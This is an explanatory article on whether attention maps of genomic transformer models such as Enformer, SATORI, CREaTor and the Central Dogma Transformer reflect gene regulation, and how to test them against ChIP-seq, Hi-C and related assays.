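# Checking the attention maps of DNA sequence models against genomic assays

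## Attention in models that read DNA, and what is claimed for it

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence by updating each position with information from the others. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the share one position gives to another in this update, and an attention map is the table of these weights for all pairs of positions. During the 2020s, researchers trained transformers on DNA and on lists of the genes active in a cell. Many of them presented the resulting maps as maps of gene regulation, in which high weights mark the stretches of DNA that control a gene. They usually supported this interpretation by showing that the maps agreed with an assay, a laboratory measurement of where proteins bind to the genome or how the genome folds. How strongly such agreement supports the interpretation depends on how the weights are calculated, what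 input the model received, and what the researchers think the map represents.

### The regulatory biology

Almost every cell in a human body carries the same DNA, about three billion base pairs long. Cell types differ because they transcribe (copy into RNA) different genes. Transcription of a gene starts at its promoter. Whether and how often it starts depends on transcription factors, proteins that bind short, characteristic DNA sequences (motifs) and change gene activity. Many of their binding sites lie in enhancers, stretches of DNA outside the promoter that raise a gene's transcription. Transcription factors often work together. For instance, GATA1 can bind only where TAL1 binds first or at the same time. *A self-attention model for inferring cooperativity between regulatory features* (Ullah and Ben-Hur, 2021) uses this case as a benchmark.

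An enhancer may lie far from the gene it regulates. Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions* that 47% of relevant enhancers lie within 20,000 base pairs (20 kb) of the gene's start and 84% within 100 kb. The paper introducing the CREaTor model reports that regulatory elements for the cancer gene *MYC* lie as far as 2 million base pairs downstream.

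DNA and the proteins that package it form chromatin, which can fold to bring an enhancer into contact with a promoter far along the sequence. A topologically associating domain (TAD) is a stretch of chromosome whose parts touch each other more than they touch the neighbouring stretches. A protein called CTCF is found at many TAD boundaries and at the ends of many chromatin loops. Boundary DNA can act as an insulator, reducing the influence of enhancers in one domain on promoters in the next.

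Laboratories can measure protein binding, chemical marks and contacts between DNA regions, but the most important thing to know is which enhancer acts on which gene, and they can seldom establish that. ChIP-seq locates a chosen protein, such as CTCF, or a chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA, such as H3K27ac, which is common at active enhancers. Hi-C counts how often pairs of DNA regions lie close together. Neither assay establishes that an enhancer acts on a particular gene. CRISPRi comes closer because it silences a chosen stretch of DNA in living cells, so experimenters can see which genes change, but the genome has far more candidate enhancers than anyone has silenced. A model that could identify the missing links between enhancers and genes would be very useful, which explains much of the interest in these models' attention weights.

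### From a dot product to a weight

Inside an attention layer every position *i* has a vector of numbers. The layer multiplies this vector by three matrices learned in training and so obtains a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. With the queries of all positions stacked into a matrix *Q* and the keys into a matrix *K*, the attention map is

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

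where *d* is the number of entries in a key. The dot product of query *i* and key *j* grows as the two vectors align. Division by √*d* keeps training stable when the vectors are long. Softmax then turns each row into positive shares that sum to 1, and the layer computes the new content of position *i* as the sum of all values *v*ⱼ, each multiplied by its weight *a*ᵢⱼ.

Take a toy sequence of four positions with *d* = 4, so that √*d* = 2, and consider the row for the promoter.

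| Position supplying the key | Dot product with the promoter's query | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter itself | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Enhancer | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 |
| Stretch without function | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| CTCF site | −2 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

Each weight is one exponential divided by the sum of them all, 11.48. The row of weights does not establish that the enhancer regulates the gene.

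But an attention weight is a share of a fixed total, so it also depends on the other positions. If the dot product for the functionless stretch rose from 0 to 4, the enhancer's weight would fall from 0.64 to 0.41, although the enhancer had not changed. The weights in a row must also sum to 1 even when the window contains no enhancer for the gene. A layer with no preference among 896 positions would give each a weight of about 0.0011.

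The update also depends on the values, which the attention map doesn't show. If each value in the toy example is a single number, say 1 for the promoter, 0 for the enhancer, 5 for the functionless stretch and 1 for the CTCF site, the update is 0.70. The functionless stretch contributes 0.44 of this with a weight of only 0.09, and the enhancer contributes nothing, although its weight is 0.64.

Real models run several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and stack such layers. Enformer, a DNA model by Avsec and colleagues, has 11 attention layers of 8 heads each, so it produces 88 maps per input. From the second layer on, the vector at a position already contains information from other positions, so a high weight on that position no longer reflects only the DNA there. Queries and keys can also come from different sources. In cross-attention between genes and DNA, the queries come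 from genes and the keys from DNA positions, so the map is a table of genes by positions.

Many models add a term for distance to the attention scores before the softmax. Enformer learns this term in training, while *DNABERT-2* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2023) fixes it in advance. Each head subtracts *m* times the distance between two positions from their score, with *m* equal to 1/2 in one head, 1/4 in the next, and so on. With *m* = 1/2, the score for a position ten places away drops by 5, which multiplies its weight before normalization by about 0.007. The term therefore tends to give nearby positions high weights. Enhancers and chromosome contacts also become sparser with distance from a gene, so the distance term alone produces some agreement between the attention map and the assay.

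### What the models read and predict

What a weight could mean in biology depends on what occupies a position, and here the models have little in common.

Enformer reads 196,608 base pairs of DNA and predicts assay signals along the middle 114,688, in 5,313 tracks for human samples and 1,643 for mouse. Convolution layers, which detect local patterns, first compress the sequence into 1,536 positions of 128 base pairs each. The attention layers then exchange information among these positions, and a final step keeps the central 896. The human training data include 2,131 ChIP-seq tracks for transcription factors and 1,860 for histone marks, so Enformer's training already covered much of the biology one might check its attention against. Enformer's only input is sequence, so its attention map for a locus is the same for liver as for blood, and differences between cell types appear only in the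 output tracks.

DNA language models are trained without assay data. Zhou and colleagues trained DNABERT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, to fill in masked pieces of the genomes of 135 species. Each position in its input is a token, a string of DNA whose length varies, from a vocabulary of 4,096. A compression algorithm built this vocabulary by merging strings that often occur next to each other, so a token border can cut through a motif. Later DNA models are much larger. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) describes versions of Evo 2 with 7 and 40 billion parameters.

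Ullah and Ben-Hur designed their model, SATORI, to find transcription factors that act together. Its first layer consists of convolution filters, many of which come to respond to a particular motif. An optional recurrent layer then carries information along the sequence, and an attention layer follows, with each position covering about six base pairs. The model learns to predict, for example, whether a stretch of promoter DNA is open in each of 164 cell types. A high attention weight between two positions counts as a candidate interaction between the filters active there. A database search then matches the filters to known motifs, and so to a pair of transcription factors. This matching is imperfect because related factors have similar motifs. In one test, SATORI paired GATA with TCF15, whose motif closely resembles that of TAL1.

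For each gene, CREaTor reads only 200 candidate regulatory elements upstream of the gene's start and 200 downstream, which come from a public catalogue and can be up to 2 million base pairs away. One transformer condenses each element's DNA sequence, ChIP-seq signals and openness signals into a vector. In a second transformer, a token that represents the gene attends to these vectors, and the model predicts the gene's expression from the result. The developers trained CREaTor on 19 human tissues and cell lines and held back K562, a leukaemia cell line that much of this field uses for testing. Because the assay signals differ between cell types, CREaTor's attention map can too, unlike Enformer's. The drawback is that the model computes its attention weights from inputs that already include CTCF and H3K27ac data.

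The Central Dogma Transformer is named after the principle that information passes from DNA to RNA to protein. Nobuyuki Ota, an independent researcher, published three versions in 2026. The first connects existing models of DNA, RNA and protein by cross-attention, and Ota calls it a proof of concept (*Central Dogma Transformer*, Ota 2026). For the second, Ota kept only the DNA model, Enformer, and trained the rest to predict how the expression of 2,361 genes changes in K562 cells after CRISPRi silences one locus (*Central Dogma Transformer II*, Ota 2026). The DNA around that locus enters as 896 bins of frozen Enformer embeddings, which are vectors computed once and not changed by training. They pass through a trained projection and two layers of self-attention, and then every gene attends to the 896 bins. The third version adds 189 surface proteins, which attend to the genes (*Central Dogma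 Transformer III*, Ota 2026).

Ota describes each row of the gene-by-DNA map as a regulatory map for that gene. The design makes this hard to accept as it stands. The window extends 57 kb to either side of the silenced locus, so for nearly all of the 2,361 genes it contains neither the promoter nor the enhancers. Three of the five silenced genes held out for testing (*CD44*, *TFRC* and *TNFSF9*) are not among the 2,361, so they have no row. And since Enformer's attention layers have already mixed information across its whole 200 kb input, the vector for a bin contains information from outside that bin's 128 base pairs.

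Geneformer and scGPT treat a cell as a sentence whose words are genes, and they read no DNA. According to *scPRINT*, Geneformer orders the genes by scaled expression and learns to fill in masked ones. Its developers report in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* that they pretrained the original on about 30 million cells. *LAIOR* describes a similar masked training task for scGPT, with more than 33 million cells. Each attention weight in these models links two genes, and the map has no coordinates along a chromosome. It is therefore most natural to compare the weights with a catalogue of which transcription factors regulate which genes, or with an experiment that switches a gene off.

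### Why the weights look readable

An attention weight connects two positions in the genome, as a regulatory interaction does. Avsec and colleagues justify using attention on the grounds that the update at a gene's start can draw directly on a distant enhancer, whereas a convolutional network has to pass the information through many layers. An attention map, with positions on both axes, also has the same shape as a Hi-C matrix, and the two look alike when printed side by side. Attention weights are convenient too, because running the model already produces them, while methods that trace an output back to the input need further computation. Ullah and Ben-Hur found their attention-based search 8 to 20 times faster than a rival method that recalculates gradients, the sensitivities of the output to small changes in the input.

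Ota designed the models with a biological interpretation of their attention in mind. For the third version, Ota lists six attention maps and assigns a biological meaning to each, including "transcriptional control" for the map from genes to DNA and "translational control" for the map from proteins to genes. These labels describe what Ota intended. Any protein can attend to any of the 2,361 genes, whether or not the gene encodes it, and the training objective measures only prediction error. In the first of the three papers, Ota is more cautious and calls the map a computational hypothesis for comparison with experimental data, which seems the right description.

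Researchers who work on language models have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains a model's output. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights in text models often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could yield almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered in *Attention is not not Explanation* that substitute weights constructed for one example at a time prove little about a trained model, and that the verdict depends on what one wants from an explanation. The same doubt arises with DNA models, since Ota found in case studies with the first Central Dogma Transformer that attention and gradients highlighted largely distinct regions. In the second paper, Ota cites both sides of the dispute and proposes validating attention against external data as the safeguard.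 But a match with ChIP-seq relates the map to the genome, so it doesn't answer Jain and Wallace's objection, which was about how the map relates to the model's output. Work on gene-list models has often checked attention against neither external data nor the model's output, and *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* criticizes later studies for adopting attention scores as stand-ins for regulation without rigorous validation.

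### Three claims

Much of the confusion comes from treating one result as evidence for three claims: that the attention map matches known biology, that the model relies on what the map shows, and that the map reveals biology not yet known. In *Central Dogma Transformer II*, Ota makes all three, writing that the maps recover known regulatory elements, that they show which elements and genes the model relies on, and that the model is an "AI microscope" for finding regulatory structure.

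The easiest of these claims to support is that attention coincides with known biology, meaning that positions with high weights overlap CTCF sites, for example, more often than expected by chance. The evidence has to come from an assay whose data the model did not receive in training or as input. Estimating the overlap expected by chance requires comparison positions that resemble the high-attention ones in distance from the gene, chromatin openness and anything else that could produce overlap by itself. Avsec and colleagues make this kind of claim when they report that Enformer attends more to TAD boundaries than to random positions. Their claim could be true even if Enformer's predictions did not depend on those weights at all.

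Reliance, or faithfulness, concerns only the model, so no laboratory measurement can settle it. Testing it requires changing the DNA at high-attention positions, or the attention weights themselves, and checking whether the prediction moves further than it does after the same change elsewhere. A map can be faithful without reflecting good biology. For example, a model may depend on a quirk of the assay that produced its training data, and a map that exposed the quirk would be faithful even if it failed every comparison with binding sites.

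People want attention maps because they might reveal new biology. *CREaTor* contains two proposals of this kind. The gene *CISH* has two enhancers that depend on each other in a way experiments had not resolved. CREaTor gave more attention from the first to the second than in the reverse direction, and the paper infers a possible hierarchy between them. The paper also proposes that a subgroup of CTCF sites helps transcription along once it has begun, though this idea comes from the vectors CREaTor computes for its elements, not from attention. The model that suggested these proposals cannot also be the evidence for them. Testing them would take a new experiment, with the prediction recorded beforehand, that disturbs both the positions the map highlights and similar positions it does not. Ullah and Ben-Hur likewise ask for experiments on the 687 interacting pairs of motifs that SATORI found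 in the plant *Arabidopsis*, which they could not validate because no database of known interactions existed.

People often argue from the first claim to the third. Ota does so openly in a passage about a gradient map, writing that "known biology validates the instrument's calibration" and that the rest of the map is then open to discovery. This reasoning is sound for a microscope, because the optics are the same for familiar and strange specimens. But a model whose DNA embeddings come from training on assay tracks may do best where those assays have signal. Suppose a map singles out 90 bins and 60 of them overlap known CTCF sites. That doesn't give the other 30 a two-in-three chance of being undiscovered CTCF sites, because the assay has already covered them and found no peak. They may be enhancers, sites that CTCF occupies in some other cell type, or errors, and the 60 overlaps don't show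 which.

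## Turning attention weights into a score that can be tested

An assay gives one value for each stretch of DNA, or for each pair of stretches. A transformer produces far more numbers. Enformer's 88 attention maps, for example, each cover 1,536 × 1,536 positions, which makes about 208 million weights for a single input. To compare the weights with an assay, researchers first have to reduce them to one number per stretch or per pair, and each step of the reduction can change which positions rank highest.

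### Combining layers and heads

The most common choice is to average the attention weights over all layers and heads. Avsec and colleagues did this over 11 layers and 8 heads for their test on enhancers, and the review *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025) describes the same procedure for EpiBERT, another genomic transformer.

Averaging counts every head equally, although heads differ a great deal. In the first Central Dogma Transformer paper, Ota shows four heads of one layer for the same DNA. One concentrates on a few positions and another spreads its weight over the whole 114 kb window, and Ota warns that averaging may hide what single heads have learned. For models that read lists of genes, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) scored 324 heads one at a time by AUROC, the probability that a randomly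 chosen true regulatory pair gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and the heads ranged from 0.34 to 0.75. A mean over all of them mixes heads that rank true pairs high with heads that rank them low. Using only the head that scored 0.75 would require confirming its score on a separate dataset, because the best of 324 heads will look good partly by luck.

SATORI instead takes the maximum over heads. The two rules can give different results even with two heads and five bins, as the following attention weights from a gene's start site show.

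| Bin | Head 1 | Head 2 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | **0.50** |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.20 |

The mean is highest for bin B, which gets moderate weight from both heads, while the maximum is highest for bin A, which gets a large weight from one head and almost none from the other. If heads specialise, the maximum seems the better rule, since averaging dilutes a specialised head's signal. But a single noisy head can produce a high maximum, and adding heads can raise the maximum but never lower it. The maxima here also sum to 1.48, so they are no longer shares of a total.

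Both rules treat each layer's map as if it stood alone. Attention rollout, a method that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits to Abnar and Zuidema, follows attention through the layers instead. It averages the heads within each layer, mixes the result half and half with the identity matrix *I*, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12 A^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

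The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which preserves a position's old vector by adding the layer's update to it. The score is one row of *R*. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), a study of image models, uses the row of the token that summarises the image. For a gene, it would be the row of the start site.

Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, the promoter attends only to itself, while a CTCF site places 0.8 of its attention on an enhancer and 0.2 on itself. In the second, the promoter places 0.8 on the CTCF site and 0.2 on itself. The promoter never attends directly to the enhancer, so the mean and maximum of that weight over layers are both 0. Rollout includes the indirect route through the CTCF site. Averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix reduces both 0.8 weights to 0.4, and multiplying them gives the enhancer a score of 0.16. The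 CTCF site scores 0.24 and the promoter 0.60.

Rollout's factor of one half is a convention, not a value derived from the model being studied. Over Enformer's 11 layers, it implies that the average route passes through attention 5.5 times and that the route that always skips attention has a weight of only 0.0005. Multiplying many such matrices also tends to make the rows of the product alike, an effect known as contraction. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) found that contraction strengthens with depth in trained models, which is a problem for anyone who wants a separate regulatory map for each gene. The same paper treats rollout as a description of how attention mass spreads and does not interpret attention as explaining predictions. *GMAR* (2025) objects that rollout still counts all heads equally, and weights each head by its gradient instead. That may well give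 a better score, but it uses the model's output, so it no longer tests attention alone.

Ota mentions rollout and GMAR as future options. They would matter for the later versions of the model, which have two layers of DNA self-attention before the gene-by-DNA map. Multiplying that map by the rollout of those two layers would at least trace each gene's attention back to the 896 Enformer vectors that enter the model.

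### Rows, columns and symmetry

Each row of an attention map sums to 1, but a column, which lists the attention one position receives, has no fixed sum.

Testing a claim about a particular gene requires the attention map's row for that gene's start site. Avsec and colleagues used this row to rank candidate enhancers, adding up the weights in a 2 kb window around each one. Uniform attention would give each window about 0.010, because 2 kb is about 1% of the input. For TAD boundaries, they used columns instead, to test whether positions in general attend more to the boundary. Columns suit boundaries, which should matter to the whole neighbourhood, but they would be wrong for linking an enhancer to a gene, because a position that attracts attention from everywhere gets a high total whichever gene is being tested.

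The distinction only partly holds for the Central Dogma Transformer. In the first version, Ota found that the attention profiles of all genes correlated above 0.99, so the table of 2,360 genes by 896 bins contains roughly one profile repeated 2,360 times. Ota attributes this to the fixed gene embeddings and to a DNA window that doesn't represent the genes' start sites. In the second version, Ota reports CTCF enrichment at 28 silenced genes, including *TFRC*, *CD44* and *TNFSF9*. These three have no row in the map, so their scores can only come from other genes' rows. Enrichment at the *TFRC* locus therefore can't be evidence about what the model associates with *TFRC*.

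Symmetrising an attention map means replacing the weights *a*ᵢⱼ and *a*ⱼᵢ with their average. A comparison with Hi-C requires this or a similar step, because contact has no direction, whereas the weight from a promoter to an enhancer may be 0.64 and the weight in the other direction 0.02. Their average, 0.33, is far from both, and the two weights are shares of different rows. Symmetrising also discards any evidence about direction, such as the hierarchy that CREaTor's developers inferred between the two *CISH* enhancers. A gene-by-DNA map is not square, so it has no such pairs of weights to average.

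### Cut-offs, and how SATORI scores pairs of motifs

Many comparisons need a list of high-attention positions, which requires a cut-off. Some studies set a minimum weight, and others keep a fixed share of the positions.

Ullah and Ben-Hur use a minimum weight. Their score has to apply to pairs of motifs, which takes several steps:

1. They keep only test sequences that SATORI classifies with confidence. In two-class tasks these are positive sequences with a predicted probability above 0.70.
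2. They take the maximum over heads, which leaves one weight for each pair of positions.
3. They look up which convolution filters are active at the two positions and assign the weight to each pair of active filters.
4. They collect these weights over all test sequences, so that every filter pair has a list, its attention profile.
5. They discard a pair if the largest weight in its profile is below 0.10. For human promoters they lowered this to 0.08 to gain sensitivity.
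6. They compare the remaining profiles with profiles from background sequences, using a rank test, and match the filters to transcription factors.

They also leave out interactions of a factor with itself, because several filters can jointly detect one motif. The interpretation depends mostly on the third step, which gives all filters active at a position the same weight, whichever of them produced it. In the variant used for the real datasets, the recurrent layer comes before attention, so the weight may also reflect a motif somewhere else. The variant without this layer found very similar interactions, which is some reassurance. The fifth step favours common motifs, because a pair that occurs in thousands of sequences has thousands of chances to reach 0.10 once.

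A minimum attention weight chosen for one model does not transfer to another, because the uniform weight depends on the number of positions. A 600 bp sequence divided into 6 bp positions has 100 of them, so a weight of 0.10 is ten times the uniform weight. With 896 bins, the same weight is about 90 times the uniform weight, and averaged maps might never reach it.

Ota avoids this problem by keeping the top 10% of bins, 89 of 896, and reports, as a useful check, that the enrichments stayed significant for cut-offs between 5% and 20%. But a percentage cut-off always selects the same number of bins, even from a map with no real peaks. It also limits the fold enrichment to 10, because the expected share of CTCF sites in the top 10% is 10%. Ota reports that 14 of the 27 genes with CTCF sites in the third paper are exactly at this limit. *ITGB1* has only two sites in its window, so it could have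 scored only 0, 5 or 10. Halving the cut-off to 5% would double the limit without any change in the model, so fold enrichments from studies with different cut-offs are not comparable.

| Score | Layers and heads | What it reads | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer, enhancers (Avsec and colleagues) | Mean over 11 layers and 8 heads | Row of the start site, summed over 2 kb | None, candidates are ranked |
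| Enformer, TAD boundaries (Avsec and colleagues) | Mean over 11 layers and 8 heads | Column of the boundary | None |
| SATORI (Ullah and Ben-Hur) | Maximum over the heads of one layer | Position pairs, assigned to active filters | Largest weight at least 0.10, or 0.08 for human promoters |
| Central Dogma Transformer II (Ota) | One cross-attention layer, no rule given for its 8 heads | 896 bins around a silenced locus | Top 10%, 89 bins |
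| Central Dogma Transformer III (Ota) | One cross-attention layer, no rule given for its 8 heads | 896 bins around a silenced locus | Top 10% for CTCF, top 20 bins for Hi-C |

The paper in the last row uses two cut-offs for the same map. Twenty bins are 2.2% of the window, and the paper gives no reason for the change. Choosing a cut-off after seeing the results requires a correction, as does choosing among heads. Where the assay allows it, ranking all candidates by score, as Avsec and colleagues do, makes a cut-off unnecessary.

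### From positions back to base pairs

Enformer's seven convolution blocks each halve the length of the sequence, and 2⁷ = 128, so position *i* in the attention maps (counting from 0) starts 128 × *i* base pairs into the input. The output leaves out the first 320 of these positions, so bin 0 of the output starts 40,960 base pairs into the input. Confusing the two numberings shifts every peak by about 41 kb. The assay must also use the same version of the reference genome as the model's input. Avsec and colleagues had to convert their enhancer coordinates from the older hg19 to hg38.

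An assay's bins can differ in size from the model's. Ota compares bins of 128 base pairs with Hi-C data at a resolution of 5 kb, so about 39 neighbouring bins share one Hi-C value. The top 20 bins could all share the same value, in which case they would amount to one observation.

DNABERT-2's tokens vary in length, so finding a token's coordinates requires adding up the lengths of all the tokens before it. After tokens of 3, 9 and 6 base pairs, the fourth starts at base 19. *DNA Language Models* (2026) puts the model's token sequences at about a fifth of the length that overlapping fixed-length tokens would give, so a token covers roughly five base pairs on average. One must then decide how to assign a token's weight to its bases. Each base can inherit the full weight, or the bases can divide it equally. If the 9-base token has a weight of 0.27 and a 2-base token has 0.10, the longer token's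 bases score higher under the first rule but lower under the second, at 0.03 per base against 0.05. Neither rule is obviously correct, and a paper should state which one it used. Changing a single base can also move the token borders around it, so the maps of a normal and a mutated sequence may not line up.

Zhou and colleagues used overlapping tokens of six bases as their comparison, and the borders of these tokens stay fixed. Because the tokens overlap, each base belongs to up to six of them, and its score has to combine their weights.

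Even when the coordinates are correct, a weight may not concern the DNA at those coordinates. Before Enformer's first attention layer, the convolutions take in nucleotides from adjacent bins, so a motif just outside a bin can be the reason for its weight. The mixing goes much further in the Central Dogma Transformer, because its bins start out as Enformer embeddings. These pass through a projection and two self-attention layers, which mix the bins again and make it harder to tell where the information came from. Ota argues, perhaps correctly, that the projection and these layers "substantially transform" the embeddings, so that the map reflects the new model's learning and not just Enformer's. A direct check would be to scramble the 128 base pairs of a high-attention bin, recompute the embeddings and see whether the bin loses its weight. If it doesn't, the bin's own sequence was not the reason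 for the weight, and an overlap with a binding site there means little.

### Patterns that don't come from the biology

An attention map can look sharp when the weights are almost equal. In the first Central Dogma Transformer paper, the caption of the attention map for the gene *FNDC5* explains that the raw weights are "nearly uniform across positions" and that Ota applied temperature scaling with *T* = 0.3 for display. In its usual form, temperature scaling raises every weight to the power 1/*T* and rescales the row to sum to 1:

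$$a'_j=\frac{a_j^{1/T}}{\sum_m a_m^{1/T}}$$

With *T* = 0.3, the power is 3.33. A bin with 10% more weight than its neighbour ends up with 37% more, and a bin with twice the weight ends up with ten times as much. The order of the bins within one row stays the same, so a top-10% list doesn't change. Scaling does change the results of a minimum-weight cutoff or a sum over a window, and it changes an average over heads if it is applied before averaging. In the two-head example above, scaling each head with *T* = 0.3 before averaging gives bin A 0.42 and bin B 0.29, which puts A ahead of B instead of behind it.

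Ota disclosed the scaling, which is fine in a figure but causes problems when conclusions are drawn from the map's peaks. Across 100 validation samples, the attention peaks lay on average 30.1 kb from the centre of the window, and 82% lay within 50 kb. These distances are about what one would expect if the peaks were random, though Ota considers them consistent with typical distances between enhancers and promoters. The window extends only 57.3 kb to either side, so a bin picked at random would lie 28.7 kb from the centre on average, and 87% of such bins would fall within 50 kb.

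A simple safeguard is to report the largest weight as a multiple of the uniform weight. Among 896 bins, a peak of 0.0013 is only 1.2 times uniform, even if it looks bright on a rescaled colour bar. The second version also produced near-uniform maps when Ota first trained it on 9,335 genes, which Ota calls attention collapse. A top-10% rule would still have returned 89 bins from that model.

Some positions, called attention sinks, collect attention whatever the input. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sinks are typically tokens with little information, such as the markers that open and close a text in BERT-family models, which include DNABERT-2. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) gives a reason that applies to any softmax: the weights in a row must sum to 1, so any attention a position doesn't need must still go somewhere. That paper discusses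 models that read from left to right, where the first token is the natural place for this excess attention. But *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found sinks in models that do not generate text strictly in that order, so DNA models, which process a whole window at once, may well have them too.

The survey identifies sinks by the unusually high total attention they receive. One might use the same column total to find important regulatory elements, so the total alone can't distinguish them from sinks. Ota's DNA map for *GFI1B* has bright vertical bands, including one at the gene's start site, and Ota interprets these bands as positions that broadly influence others. That may be right, but the window is centred on the start site by design, so a bias toward the central bin would produce the same band. Moving the window by 10 kb would show which explanation is correct, because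 a band that reflects the promoter should move with the promoter.

In their TAD analysis, Avsec and colleagues averaged the attention maps of 1,500 sequences centred on a boundary and subtracted the average of 1,500 sequences with no particular centring. This cancels out positions that attract attention in every input. If such a sink remains, one should remove it and rescale the rest of the row before comparing loci. A bin with a weight of 0.04 has 10% of the remaining attention when the sink has 0.60, but 5% when the sink has 0.20.

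The same subtraction does not remove distance effects from a ranking of enhancers. Enformer's distance term can still rank a nearby candidate above a distant one even if the nearby candidate's sequence contributes nothing. Dividing each weight by the average weight at the same distance from many other start sites can correct for this. Suppose a bin 10 kb away has a weight of 0.004 where the average is 0.005, and a bin 60 kb away has a weight of 0.001 where the average is 0.0004. The near bin ranks higher by raw weight, but the far bin ranks higher after correction, with a score of 2.5 compared with 0.8. Upstream and downstream positions should have separate averages, because half of Enformer's distance functions distinguish the two directions, and Avsec and colleagues found that the model predicted much worse without them.

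Whether to correct for distance depends on the claim. Real enhancers are more common near their genes, so we can reasonably keep the distance effect in a score for finding enhancers. If the claim is that the model recognises enhancers by their sequence, the score must still identify them after the distance effect is removed.

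## Choosing an assay: what each one measures and where it errs

The choice of assay depends on whether the attention scores describe single stretches of DNA or pairs of them. A score for single stretches, such as the total attention a bin receives, suits an assay of protein binding or chromatin openness. A score for pairs, such as the attention weight from a gene's start site to an enhancer, needs an assay of physical contact between the two or of the enhancer's effect on the gene.

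A mismatch between an assay and the claim it is used to test is easy to overlook because the assays partly agree with one another. An active enhancer usually lies in open chromatin, binds several transcription factors, carries certain histone marks, and often touches the promoter it acts on. An attention score that tracks one of these properties will also partly agree with measurements of the others, so a good match with ChIP-seq doesn't establish that the attention weights link enhancers to the right genes.

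### Where a protein binds

ChIP-seq first uses formaldehyde to fix proteins to the DNA they touch, as *Leveraging biological replicates to improve analysis in ChIP-seq experiments* describes. Experimenters then break the DNA into small fragments with sound waves and use an antibody against the chosen protein to pull out the fragments attached to it. They release the DNA from these fragments, sequence it and align the reads to the genome. The reads pile up around the places where the protein was bound. These piles are narrow for a transcription factor, but some histone marks spread over several nucleosomes, which are spools of protein that each hold about 150 base pairs of DNA.

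A program called a peak caller decides which piles of reads count as peaks. It compares the reads in each region with a background model, often a Poisson or negative binomial distribution, according to *Peak calling by Sparse Enrichment Analysis for CUT&RUN chromatin profiling*. Suppose a window of 200 base pairs contains 12 reads where the model predicts 4. The Poisson probability of 12 or more reads is about 0.0009. The genome has some 15 million such windows, so at that rate about 14,000 would reach 12 reads by chance. Peak callers therefore need strict thresholds, and weak but real binding falls below them. The absence of a peak means only that the signal didn't pass the threshold. Comparing attention with the continuous signal as well as with the peaks will show whether a result depends on the threshold.

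Formaldehyde can also create false binding sites, or hide the part of the protein that the antibody recognises. Skene and Henikoff (2017), in *An efficient targeted nuclease strategy for high-resolution mapping of DNA binding sites*, introduced CUT&RUN, which does not use formaldehyde. The antibody enters unfixed nuclei and attaches to the protein. An enzyme that binds the antibody cuts the DNA on both sides of the protein once the experimenters add calcium, and the small fragments drift out of the nucleus while most of the genome stays behind. The two yeast transcription factors they tested protected only about 20 base pairs each, and the method needed about a tenth as many reads as ChIP-seq. But the enzyme can also reach DNA that is only close to the protein in the folded chromosome. Skene and Henikoff used this to map the contacts of CTCF sites, comparing their results with ChIP-seq done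 without formaldehyde. Without such a comparison, a CUT&RUN peak for CTCF may be a contact rather than a binding site.

The choice of assay changes the list of positives. *CUT&Tag recovers up to half of ENCODE ChIP-seq histone acetylation peaks* (Abbasova, Urbanaviciute and colleagues, 2025) compared CUT&Tag, a relative of CUT&RUN, with ChIP-seq from ENCODE, the public consortium that produced much of the data in this field. In K562 cells, CUT&Tag recovered on average 54% of ENCODE's peaks for two histone marks, mostly the strongest ones. The results also depended on the program used to call peaks. With MACS2, one antibody fell short of the study's requirement that at least 75% of its peaks appear in ENCODE's list. Another program, SEACR, was slightly more precise overall. An attention map that highlights weak enhancers could therefore match the ChIP-seq list but disagree with the CUT&Tag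 list for the same cell line.

### How far to trust a peak

Two ChIP-seq experiments on the same protein in the same cell line can give very different results. In *Variable reproducibility in genome-scale public data*, Devailly, Mantsoki and colleagues (2015) examined 57 cases in which ENCODE had repeated an experiment but not merged the results. In 26 cases, at least half the peaks in each list appeared in all the repeats. In 13, one experiment looked like a more sensitive version of another, and in the other 18 the lists conflicted. These cases are not typical of ENCODE, which had kept the repeats separate because they differed in antibody, laboratory or protocol. But someone who downloads the first file listed for a protein is in a similar situation.

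Agreement between replicates also limits how closely an attention map can be expected to match an assay. If a repeat experiment recovers 60% of the peaks, a map that recovers 55% does nearly as well as repeating the assay. For read counts, *Practical Guidelines for the Comprehensive Analysis of ChIP-seq Data* gives typical correlations of above 0.9 between good replicates and 0.3 to 0.4 between unrelated samples. An attention score that correlates at 0.3 with a CTCF track may therefore match it no better than an unrelated protein's track would. The same guidelines recommend filtering peaks by the irreproducible discovery rate (IDR), which keeps those that rank consistently in both replicates, and a validation should start from a list filtered this way.

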